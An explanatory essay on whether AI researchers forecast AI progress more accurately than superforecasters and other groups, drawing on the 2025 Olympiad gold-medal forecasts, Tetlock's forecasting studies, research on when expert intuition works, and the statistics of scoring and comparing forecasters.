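# Does AI Research Expertise Make Forecasts About AI More Accurate?

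## What does it mean to trust AI experts about the future of AI?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) shape research budgets, investments, careers and laws, and forecasters often disagree. Some build AI systems. Others study economies, work on preventing harm from AI, or know little about the technology but have predicted accurately on other subjects. It seems natural to give most weight to those who know the field best, and researchers can now test whether their forecasts are more accurate by comparing them with a growing number of outcomes.

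One of the clearest cases comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran a tournament that asked two groups when this would happen. Superforecasters, generalists whom researchers had picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on world politics, gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by July 2025. Domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the field a question is about, gave it 8.6%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports both figures.

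An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the contest's six problems within the students' time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the contest's coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students, about 8% of whom win gold. A year earlier, the company's systems scored 28 points, enough for silver, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems then needed two to three days of computing.

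So the experts came closer, but only because they thought the event improbable while the superforecasters thought it very improbable. The result surprised insiders too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reached the same score with an unreleased model. Alex Wei, who worked on it, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when a colleague asked him in his first week at the company when a model would win IMO gold, he thought 2025 was really unlikely. According to Scientific American (2025), three people began the attempt as a long shot a few months before the contest.

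### Who makes forecasts about AI

Academic AI researchers know the published methods in detail, including where they fail, and can often tell whether a better test score reflects a new idea or just more computing power. But they don't see a company's newest system until the public does, or slightly before.

Researchers and engineers at AI companies see new capabilities earlier than outsiders do. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a thread in which Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that at a leading laboratory "you usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". Brown added that the Olympiad result had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI, because the techniques were so recent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the companies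 also hold the best data on how far AI already speeds up AI research, such as records of code changes and internal productivity figures. Language models drafted most of this publication from RAND, a US research organisation, and people then checked and revised it. Knowing about capabilities some months early helps a good deal with forecasts about next spring, but much less with forecasts about the next decade.

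The leaders of AI firms know how much computing power their firms have ordered, which projects they will fund, and when they plan to release a model. Their forecasts are therefore partly statements of plans, and they can help make those forecasts come true.

Economists know how technologies spread once they exist. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when ordinary products use it and when it has measurable effects on society. AI researchers typically forecast the capability and economists the effects. One person may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, by 2030, while another expects no major effect on employment until 2045, and both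 may be right.

Safety specialists' job is to prevent harm from advanced AI. They study how AI systems fail, mislead users or serve malicious ones, and many have spent years thinking about outcomes, such as a loss of human control, that rarely come up in the other groups' daily work. Superforecasters start with no special knowledge of AI and rely on general forecasting skills. They look for comparable events, check how often those happened, weigh the public evidence, and make a numerical forecast.

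One person can fill several of these roles. Dario Amodei did AI research at OpenAI, wrote on AI safety, and now leads Anthropic, a rival company, so his forecasts could go under three of the headings above. Surveys still have to assign people to categories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has answered repeated questions about AI since 2025. At its launch, the panel included 76 respondents classed as industry experts, only 20 of whom worked for one of five leading AI companies. A finding about "industry" in such a survey is therefore mostly about people outside those companies. The panel also had no separate category for safety specialists, who could be listed under computer science, industry or policy.

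### Three claims inside one piece of advice

People who say that we should trust AI experts often fail to distinguish three claims: that experts understand AI better than other people do, that they forecast its future more accurately, and that the rest of us should act on their forecasts.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI experts understand how AI systems work. Wei, unlike any superforecaster, helped build a system that wrote gold-medal proofs. But Wei had thought it unlikely that a system would do this by then. Explaining how a system works is different from predicting when a better one will arrive, which depends on money, how many people pursue an approach, and ideas nobody has had yet.

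Someone who understands AI can't necessarily predict its future. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, briefly gives reasons for and against trusting their forecasts. A long study of political experts had found them worse at prediction than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI depends on scientific breakthroughs, which seem even harder to predict. On the other hand, progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several other technical fields has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs were not, and performance in parts of AI showed similar trends. Experts could use these trends in their forecasts, but so could anyone who can extend a line on a graph. The trends are therefore a reason to think AI progress is predictable, but not quite a reason to think AI experts will predict it best.

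Whether others should follow expert forecasts depends partly on things that no forecast contains, such as the cost of preparing and the loss from being unprepared. Suppose a school system in 2022 could have prepared for machine-written proofs at a cost of 5, and would otherwise have lost 100 if the machines arrived by July 2025. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of their arrival exceeds 5%, so the domain experts' forecast of 8.6% favours preparing and the superforecasters' 2.3% favours waiting. If the possible loss were 1,000, the threshold would drop to 0.5%. Both forecasts would then favour preparing, and it would not matter much which group was more accurate. Sarma and colleagues argue that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts can reasonably choose differently because they have different aims, options and tolerance for risk. They also note that a probability alone gives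 little information about whether a given action would change it.

Only the claim about forecasting can be scored. Someone can write down a probability and later compare it with what happened. Forecasts on the largest questions can't be scored yet. For example, nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived under any definition shared by the people debating it.

### How a forecast gets a score

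Scoring a forecast requires a question with a definite answer. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that saying something "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, depending on context, and that a forecaster who appears to be wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. A usable question rules out these defenses in advance. One from a US government tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. He resigned in November 2011, which made it a resolved question, meaning one whose outcome is known, so forecasts on it can be scored. Such precision narrows the question somewhat. Forecasting websites that ask about AGI must write concrete criteria for it, and narrow criteria are easier to meet than the broad idea. Sarma and colleagues think this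 probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than those in expert surveys.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Measuring calibration takes many questions. Even with perfect calibration, about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance will happen, so the IMO result alone doesn't show that any forecaster was poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning has excellent calibration but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

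The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; lower is better. Treat the IMO forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question about July 2025 and they come out like this:

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

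A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no system had reached gold by then, both groups would have scored below 0.01, with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so stating a higher or lower probability than q makes the expected score worse. Some studies, including *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so their scale runs from 0 to 2. Halving their scores for yes-or-no questions puts them on the scale above.

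An aggregate forecast combines many forecasts into one, usually by taking their median. Pooling helps when people err in different directions. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, but the midpoint forecast of 40% gets a better 0.36. In the tournament that included the Berlusconi question, Tetlock and colleagues got their largest single gain, about 35% over plain averaging, from statistical methods that included moving the pooled probability further from 50%. The reasoning is that each member has only part of the evidence, so the average is too close to 50%. Pooling doesn't correct a lean that all members share, and on the IMO question both groups leaned towards "not yet". Because pooling can improve accuracy by itself, comparing one group's median with a single member of another group is unfair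 to the individual.

Finally, a score should be compared with that of a simple baseline, a mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that people should be able to beat. Baselines are harder to beat than they sound because, over short periods, things often stay the same. Most governments, for example, survive any given month. But a "no change" rule misses the changes that do occur. It would have put the chance of an AI gold medal at zero and earned the worst possible score of 1.

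### How superforecasters earned the name

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, studied the political experts whose forecasts were less accurate than crude extrapolation. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" could mean. He spent years collecting predictions that he could check, and published the disappointing results in 2005. They left open whether anyone could do better, and the US intelligence community funded research to find out.

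The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Rival teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical events, months to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests, but they didn't need professional knowledge of the subjects in the questions.

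The first year began with 2,246 participants. When it ended, the project put the top 2%, 60 people, into five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, the superforecasters' first-week forecasts averaged a Brier score of about 0.13 (after halving), against 0.23 for people who worked alone without training. Part of that gap came from teamwork, but ordinary teams whose members had taken a short course in probability still scored 0.20. The superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two years running, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Tetlock and colleagues left open how much the flattering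 label and the stimulating company had contributed.

Superforecasters have since become the human standard for forecasting systems, which are AI systems set up to research questions and give probabilities. Harford reports the October 2026 standings on ForecastBench, a running comparison in which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10. The comparison between people and AI systems is loose because the people answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The scores are statistically adjusted for difficulty, but the adjustment grows less reliable over time.

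The tournament that gave superforecasters their name had questions about oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. In its first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. The 2022 IMO question took about three years to resolve, and it concerned a technical field in which the superforecasters had almost no track record.

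## When does knowing a field make someone better at predicting it?

The superforecasters who answered the Olympiad question knew little about AI. Knowing a field improves predictions much more in some fields than in others. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, while experienced stockbrokers tend to perform poorly, so experience alone can't explain the difference.

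### Reliable signs and quick feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their minds, and needed no other. Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training as a young man in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even when figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition.

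For expertise to improve prediction, the environment has to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go together with what happens next. A burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, but public information probably contains no such signs of where a share price is heading, because traders would already have acted on them. The professional also needs a chance to learn the cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. This learning is possible even when chance plays a large part in the results. Good poker players lose many hands, but they play so many that they can learn which bets pay off.

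Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his predictions.

James Shanteau compared professions in a 1992 review, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Many of these poorly performing professions involve predicting what other people will do. The professions that did well more often had predictable outcomes,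 good feedback and subject matter that stayed the same while the expert examined it.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical of experts. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements about a conflict, but little or none on long-term ones. Experts can carry confidence from tasks they do well over to tasks they do badly, without noticing the difference. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their judgement.

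In 1991, Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson described experts who know a great deal about their subject but predict little better as a result. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count Camerer and Johnson among the sceptics. They also describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specific conditions.

Knowledge may fail to improve predictions partly because people apply it inconsistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to sort patients into psychotic and neurotic from the results of a personality test. He then worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, turned those weights into a formula, and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. So the clinicians did know something useful, but they applied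 it differently from one case to the next, while the formulas used the same weights every time. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found mechanical prediction clearly better than human judgment in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. The formulas were still often wrong, because the tasks were generally noisy or complex.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, however, and a forecast doesn't have to be intuitive. Someone predicting AI progress can spend a week plotting past results and looking up how long similar developments took. A lack of reliable cues would still limit them, but poor feedback should matter less to someone who can consult a written record.

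### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is the best-known test of whether expertise helps with prediction. It ran for almost 20 years and covered 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Tetlock gave them three possible outcomes for each question and had them divide ten points among them, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. For example, they predicted whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or in between. Tetlock and colleagues put the total at about 29,000 predictions. The Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361, nearly three times as many, probably because it counts each outcome separately.

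According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert's forecasts were slightly less accurate than crude extrapolation and only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They infer that the task itself was impossible, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee far ahead.

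But the comparison group may not have been so ordinary. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed every study they could find that compared experts with skilled forecasters. Gavin Leech later went back to Tetlock's book and reported that the "dilettantes" in its main experiment also had doctorates, just not in the precise area of the question. Both groups did far better than undergraduates. If Leech is right, the study shows that specialists on a region gained little over educated experts on other regions, not that knowing about politics is useless for predicting it. The equivalent test in AI might compare researchers on language models with researchers on robotics, rather than with superforecasters.

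The experts who drew on many theories and sources, whom Tetlock called foxes, predicted more accurately than the hedgehogs, who explained everything through one big idea. Experts with a strong need for settled answers were especially likely to overrate their accuracy on long-range questions within their own field. They were also reluctant to admit mistakes.

Tetlock and colleagues caution that the study wasn't designed to elicit participants' best work. The experts had nothing to compete for, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. In the later tournament, which had public winners and mostly short-range questions, the superforecasters stayed accurate, which would be hard to explain if political events were simply unpredictable. So predictability can vary within a subject, which may contain useful cues about the next three months and almost none about the next ten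 years. Experts can also learn from short-range questions because they get the answers while they still remember their reasoning.

### Social scientists in the first year of COVID-19

Political experts might do badly because their questions are about single events, such as a coup or a resignation. Social scientists study broad trends, for which they have data and tested theories. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested whether this helps them forecast. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists predicted monthly values for the coming year of up to twelve measures of American society, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. They received more than three years of past data on each. A sample of 802 members of the public made the same kind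 of forecasts from the same data. In a second round that November, 120 teams predicted the remaining six months.

Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They were significantly better on four of the twelve measures: life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers. A further analysis gave strong evidence of a lead only for life satisfaction, and even there the curves summarising each group's forecasts overlapped. Individual laypeople probably made larger errors, with some forecasts too high and others too low. If so, pooling their forecasts would have removed much of the scientists' lead.

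The simple baselines were hard to beat too. The study used the average of past values, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen before), and a straight line through the past data. The scientists beat all three on one measure in the first round and on five in the second. Even compared with only the five best forecasts for each measure, the straight line did better about half the time.

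However, teams did better if a member had published on the topic, and also if a member had entered forecasting tournaments before. Both effects were small, each accounting for 1% or less of the variation in accuracy that the other factors left unexplained. The teams' methods mattered more. About half relied on intuition or theory alone, and in the first round these did no better than the public. Teams that built past data into their forecasts did beat the public, and simpler statistical models beat complicated ones. The scientists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

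The pandemic also made the year hard to forecast. Several of the measures moved unusually far when it began and then drifted back, but the teams had forecast values close to the last few they had seen. Their errors were therefore larger in the first six months than in the next six, although forecasts normally get less accurate further into the future. Scientists who had studied life satisfaction for twenty years had never studied it in a lockdown, so their experience of its usual pattern was little help when that pattern broke.

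In epidemiology, the evidence from the pandemic on whether experts predict better is mixed. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written by Leech and Yagudin for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. A separate project compared experts with experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious diseases. The forecasters were only 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts in that project had chosen to take part in forecasting, so they were probably better at it than their colleagues.

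### Did superforecasters beat analysts who had secret information?

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% goes back to a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius. He wrote that the top forecasters in the government's tournament "performed about 30 percent better" than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Ignatius attributed the figure to a participant in the project and didn't describe the comparison.

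The study that people usually cite for the claim came later and was never published. In it, Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, compared the Good Judgment Project with a market in which intelligence staff made forecasts on a classified network. In such a market, a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date might trade at 60 cents, which means the traders as a group see a roughly 60% chance of a test (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). The analysts traded in points instead of money. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts over the market's lifetime.

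Goldstein found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market, on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm the figure in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions. They also note that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so the column's 30% must have come from another source, which nobody has identified.

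The 34.7% result is real, but the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, so it doesn't compare superforecasters with analysts. Leech and Yagudin, like others before them, originally described the result as a victory for superforecasters. They corrected their review after a reader objected and the company confirmed that no pool in the study consisted of superforecasters alone.

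The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts used a market with few trades. The project took its volunteers' latest probabilities, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the result away from 50%. Leech and Yagudin argue that this difference explains much of the gap, because the project also ran its own market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. According to IFP, the amateurs' edge in the like-for-like comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant. The average individual volunteer was notably less accurate than the intelligence community. So the amateurs' advantage came largely from how the project combined their forecasts, and nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if their forecasts had been combined the same way.

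Good Judgment's partial answer is that the project ran a market for superforecasters only in the following year, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the method that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by a similar margin. The inference is reasonable, but it combines results from two different years and sets of questions. It also compares people picked for their accuracy with analysts who were not, and the best 2% of the analysts might have done very well too.

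Many of the analysts may not have been experts on what they were forecasting, either. In a reply to Leech and Yagudin, Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on government forecasting, noted that intelligence analysts tend to specialise, while the questions covered many subjects. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble, perhaps to take a break from their usual work.

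Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found the analysts' market more accurate than the reports that analysts write for a living. But the reports express likelihood in words, so five analysts who had not written them had to read them and turn the words into probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes the result because these readers' probabilities for the reports were about as accurate as their own forecasts on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores. The study may therefore have measured how well the readers forecast rather than how accurate the reports were.

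Secret information sometimes helps. From early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine as notable, and later as very high. IFP notes that Metaculus users didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022, and that days before the battle of Kyiv they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. This is a single case, but one would expect insiders to predict better here, because the best evidence was about preparations that outsiders could only partly see.

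### What the conditions predict for AI researchers

AI researchers get very good feedback on some questions and very poor feedback on others. Someone who trains a model can watch its errors fall within hours, and learns within days or weeks how it scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Researchers do this many times a year, and the results are numbers that often follow a regular trend. If Kahneman and Klein are right, this should make researchers skilled at judging whether a method will work and roughly how well the next model will do on a familiar test. Leech and Yagudin likewise suspect that expertise helps more in machine learning than in politics, because predicting how models improve requires understanding how they improve, but they give this idea only 40% confidence.

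A researcher's forecasting skill should decline as questions move further from their own experiments, such as a question about when any company in the world will pass some threshold. It should also decline when methods change, as they did shortly before the Olympiad gold medal.

The adoption and economic effects of AI take years to appear, and are then hard to separate from the effects of other changes. A researcher who predicted in 2016 that AI would replace some profession within a decade has had to wait ten years for one piece of feedback. Building models gives no practice at making such predictions. Economists don't get quick feedback either, but their knowledge of earlier technologies should give them at least a modest advantage.

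No catastrophe caused by advanced AI has happened, so safety specialists and superforecasters can't have learned from past outcomes how to turn the other evidence they have into an accurate probability. Their forecasts may still be right, but they depend on arguments, and a forecaster's seniority or confidence is weak evidence that those arguments are good.

The theory also predicts that researchers who are right about training runs week after week, and so have good reason to trust their judgement, may mistakenly keep trusting it when asked about unemployment in 2040. Their lead over well-informed generalists should be largest on next year's technical results and should shrink, perhaps to nothing, on questions about society and the distant future. If their lead were just as large on employment as on benchmark scores, the theory would be wrong about AI.

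## How can one test whether one group forecasts AI better than another?

If AI researchers are good at predicting next year's technical results but no better than others at predicting employment in 2040, their scores should eventually show it. But one group may also score better for reasons other than knowledge, such as working longer on its answers, replying later, or receiving questions that suited it. Organisers have to rule out these causes before the outcomes are known. Metaculus made this point in 2024 when planning to compare human forecasters with AI forecasting systems, noting that once the results are in, one can usually find a scoring method that supports the preferred answer.

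The choice of scoring rule can change which group wins, as an invented example shows. Two groups forecast ten events, one of which happens. The first group gave each event a 1% chance, and the second gave each 20%. The first group wins narrowly on the Brier score, by 0.098 to 0.100 (lower is better). But the second wins clearly on the logarithmic score, by 0.36 to 0.47, because that score penalises confident errors much more heavily. Both scores are respectable and reward honest forecasts, so the organisers need to choose one in advance.

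### Setting up the comparison

The organisers should first write down who belongs to which group. AI researchers often move between universities and companies, and someone who joins a study as an academic may work for OpenAI by the time a question resolves. LEAP, the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), classifies people by the main affiliation they give when they enrol, even if the organisers found them through another route. Because this rule applies before anyone's accuracy is known, nobody can use it to move good forecasters into a favoured group.

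How each group's members were selected also matters. The comparison of superforecasters with intelligence analysts was flawed because only the superforecasters were selected for accuracy. To test what knowledge adds, researchers would select the experts for accuracy too.

Both groups then need to answer identical questions on the same dates. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Forecasters predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours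 and 6 minutes. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, so anyone who replied in the last few days could have already seen most of the expected progress. If one group tends to answer late, it will look more skilled than it is. Metaculus avoided this problem by comparing the forecasts that stood at one fixed time, and it hid them until then so that nobody could copy them.

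Equal information is harder to define. An organiser who wants to know which group reasons better should give everyone the same background file and ask them to use only that. But someone deciding whose forecasts to rely on wants experts to use everything they know, including things outsiders can't find out. A group could do better on one test and worse on the other. LEAP gives all its respondents the same background figures and lets them do further research. According to Murphy and colleagues, several panelists skip questions because they have insider information. They may well be right to do so, but it removes the forecasts that would show how much such information helps.

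The groups in LEAP also differ in time and pay. Murphy and colleagues report that experts received about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, yet the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median expert 44. Members of the public received $8 and spent 29 minutes. The clock stopped whenever people left the survey page, so the true times are probably longer. If superforecasters are more accurate, the extra 46 minutes may be part of the reason. Equal pay wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the same amount is a weaker incentive for a well-paid engineer than for a retired hobbyist. A better test would set a minimum time and then check whether the gap in accuracy persists among people who worked equally long.

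Large prizes for the top few forecasters can encourage people to exaggerate, because someone who believes 70% but says 95% gives up some expected accuracy for a better chance of coming first. Payments that rise steadily with accuracy don't have this problem.

### Scoring the same questions

The organisers subtract one group's score from the other's on every question that both answered, then average the differences. This removes much of the luck that the groups share. Suppose each group's Brier scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.3 across questions, mainly because some outcomes surprise everybody. If the two groups' scores have a correlation of 0.78, the differences between them have a standard deviation of only 0.2. If the groups had answered separate sets of questions, each would have needed four and a half times as many to detect the same gap.

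Missing answers can badly distort a ranking. In Metaculus's interim results, one AI system ranked 40th among the AI systems but first when each was compared with the human professionals. This was partly because the system gave a 1% chance to a music award outcome that happened, while the median AI system gave it 62%. The professionals hadn't been asked that question, so it hurt the system only in the ranking among AI systems. Metaculus attributed such differences to noise.

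Organisers also have to compare one group's median with the other's median, or typical individuals with typical individuals. For example, five people might give an event chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores average 0.44, but their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.24 and 0.16. The mean forecast is better by 0.08 in both cases, because its score always equals the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. If a second group of five gave exactly the same forecasts, comparing the first group's mean with the second group's individuals would make the first group look better by 0.08.

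There is no such guarantee for the median. In this example the median is 30%, which scores worse than the average member does if the event happens. Over many questions, though, the median usually scores better than the average member too. Larger groups tend to give steadier medians, so if one group has 300 members and the other has 60, it is fairer to draw random sets of 60 from the larger group and score the median of each set.

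### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the difference in score per question has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one group really is better by 0.02. With n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error (its typical distance from the true gap) of 0.2/√n. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For this, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second. So

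n = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28² = 784

Large gaps are far easier to detect. In the government tournament, superforecasters led untrained people who worked alone by about 0.10. With the same standard deviation, 32 questions would be enough to detect that gap. A tournament with 40 questions would detect a true gap of 0.02 only about one time in ten. If such a tournament finds no significant difference, a very large lead is unlikely, but the two groups may still differ by an amount worth knowing about.

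Recruiting more forecasters doesn't make up for having too few questions. If a thousand people answer ten questions, one can measure very precisely how that group did on those ten. But they all faced the same ten outcomes, and a different ten might have favoured the other group.

### Why AI questions come in clusters

The figure of 784 holds only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI mostly aren't. One LEAP question asked how the best AI models would do on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. A new training method that improves reasoning in general could raise all of these scores within months. The group that expected faster progress would then have the better forecast on every test, although it had been right about only one thing. This is plausible, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future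 of AI Research* reports that benchmark results in late 2025 outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In a period like that, a general expectation of fast progress improves a group's score on many questions.

Statisticians correct for this with a multiplier. If questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of r, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.3, that is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 784 questions become about 2,900, in 290 clusters. LEAP asks five or six questions a month. At that rate it would take about twelve years to ask 784 questions and more than forty to ask 2,900, and then one would have to wait for the answers. (Many of its questions have several parts or dates, but those are clusters too.)

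Adding more benchmarks to a cluster soon stops helping. If the correlation between questions is 0.3, ten questions give about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would give less than 3.4. Asking about other subjects helps much more, as does repeating the exercise in other years, when the trend may have changed.

Metaculus handles the problem by giving related questions less weight. Its example is a set of 15 questions on which countries would confirm infections with a type of mpox, a viral disease. The answers are linked because many countries will report cases if the disease spreads, and few will if it stays contained. The set therefore deserves more weight than one question but much less than fifteen. For a group of N logically related questions, Metaculus gives each a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three questions count as 1.5 and ten as about 3.1. The formula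 is a rule of thumb, and Metaculus admits that the degree of correlation is often a matter of judgement. After the weighted equivalent of 47 questions, Metaculus still could not tell whether its leading AI system was better or worse than the professionals. It concluded that forecasting tournaments contain far more noise than most people, including its own staff, would think.

### How the choice of questions can favour a group

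Suppose a bold group and a cautious group each answer two kinds of question. One kind is about whether AI will pass some benchmark score by a certain date, and 60% of these resolve "yes". The other is about rare events, such as a government shutting down a major AI model, and 5% of these resolve "yes". Within each kind, a group gives every question the same probability.

| | Benchmarks: forecast | Benchmarks: Brier score | Rare events: forecast | Rare events: Brier score |
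|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold group | 60% | 0.240 | 25% | 0.088 |
| Cautious group | 40% | 0.280 | 5% | 0.048 |
| Past frequency | 60% | 0.240 | 5% | 0.048 |

The bold group wins by 0.02 when there are 30 benchmark questions and 10 about rare events, but the cautious group wins by 0.02 when those numbers are swapped. Neither group changes its forecasts, so the overall winner depends mainly on the mix of questions.

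The bottom row is a simple baseline, which predicts that such events will happen as often as they did before. It scores the same as the better group on both kinds of question, so neither group has shown any ability to tell which benchmarks would be beaten or which rare events would occur. Readers could not see this from the two groups' scores alone. If the baseline instead continues a past trend, the organisers have to decide beforehand where the trend starts and whether it is a straight line or a curve, since with AI the two soon end up far apart.

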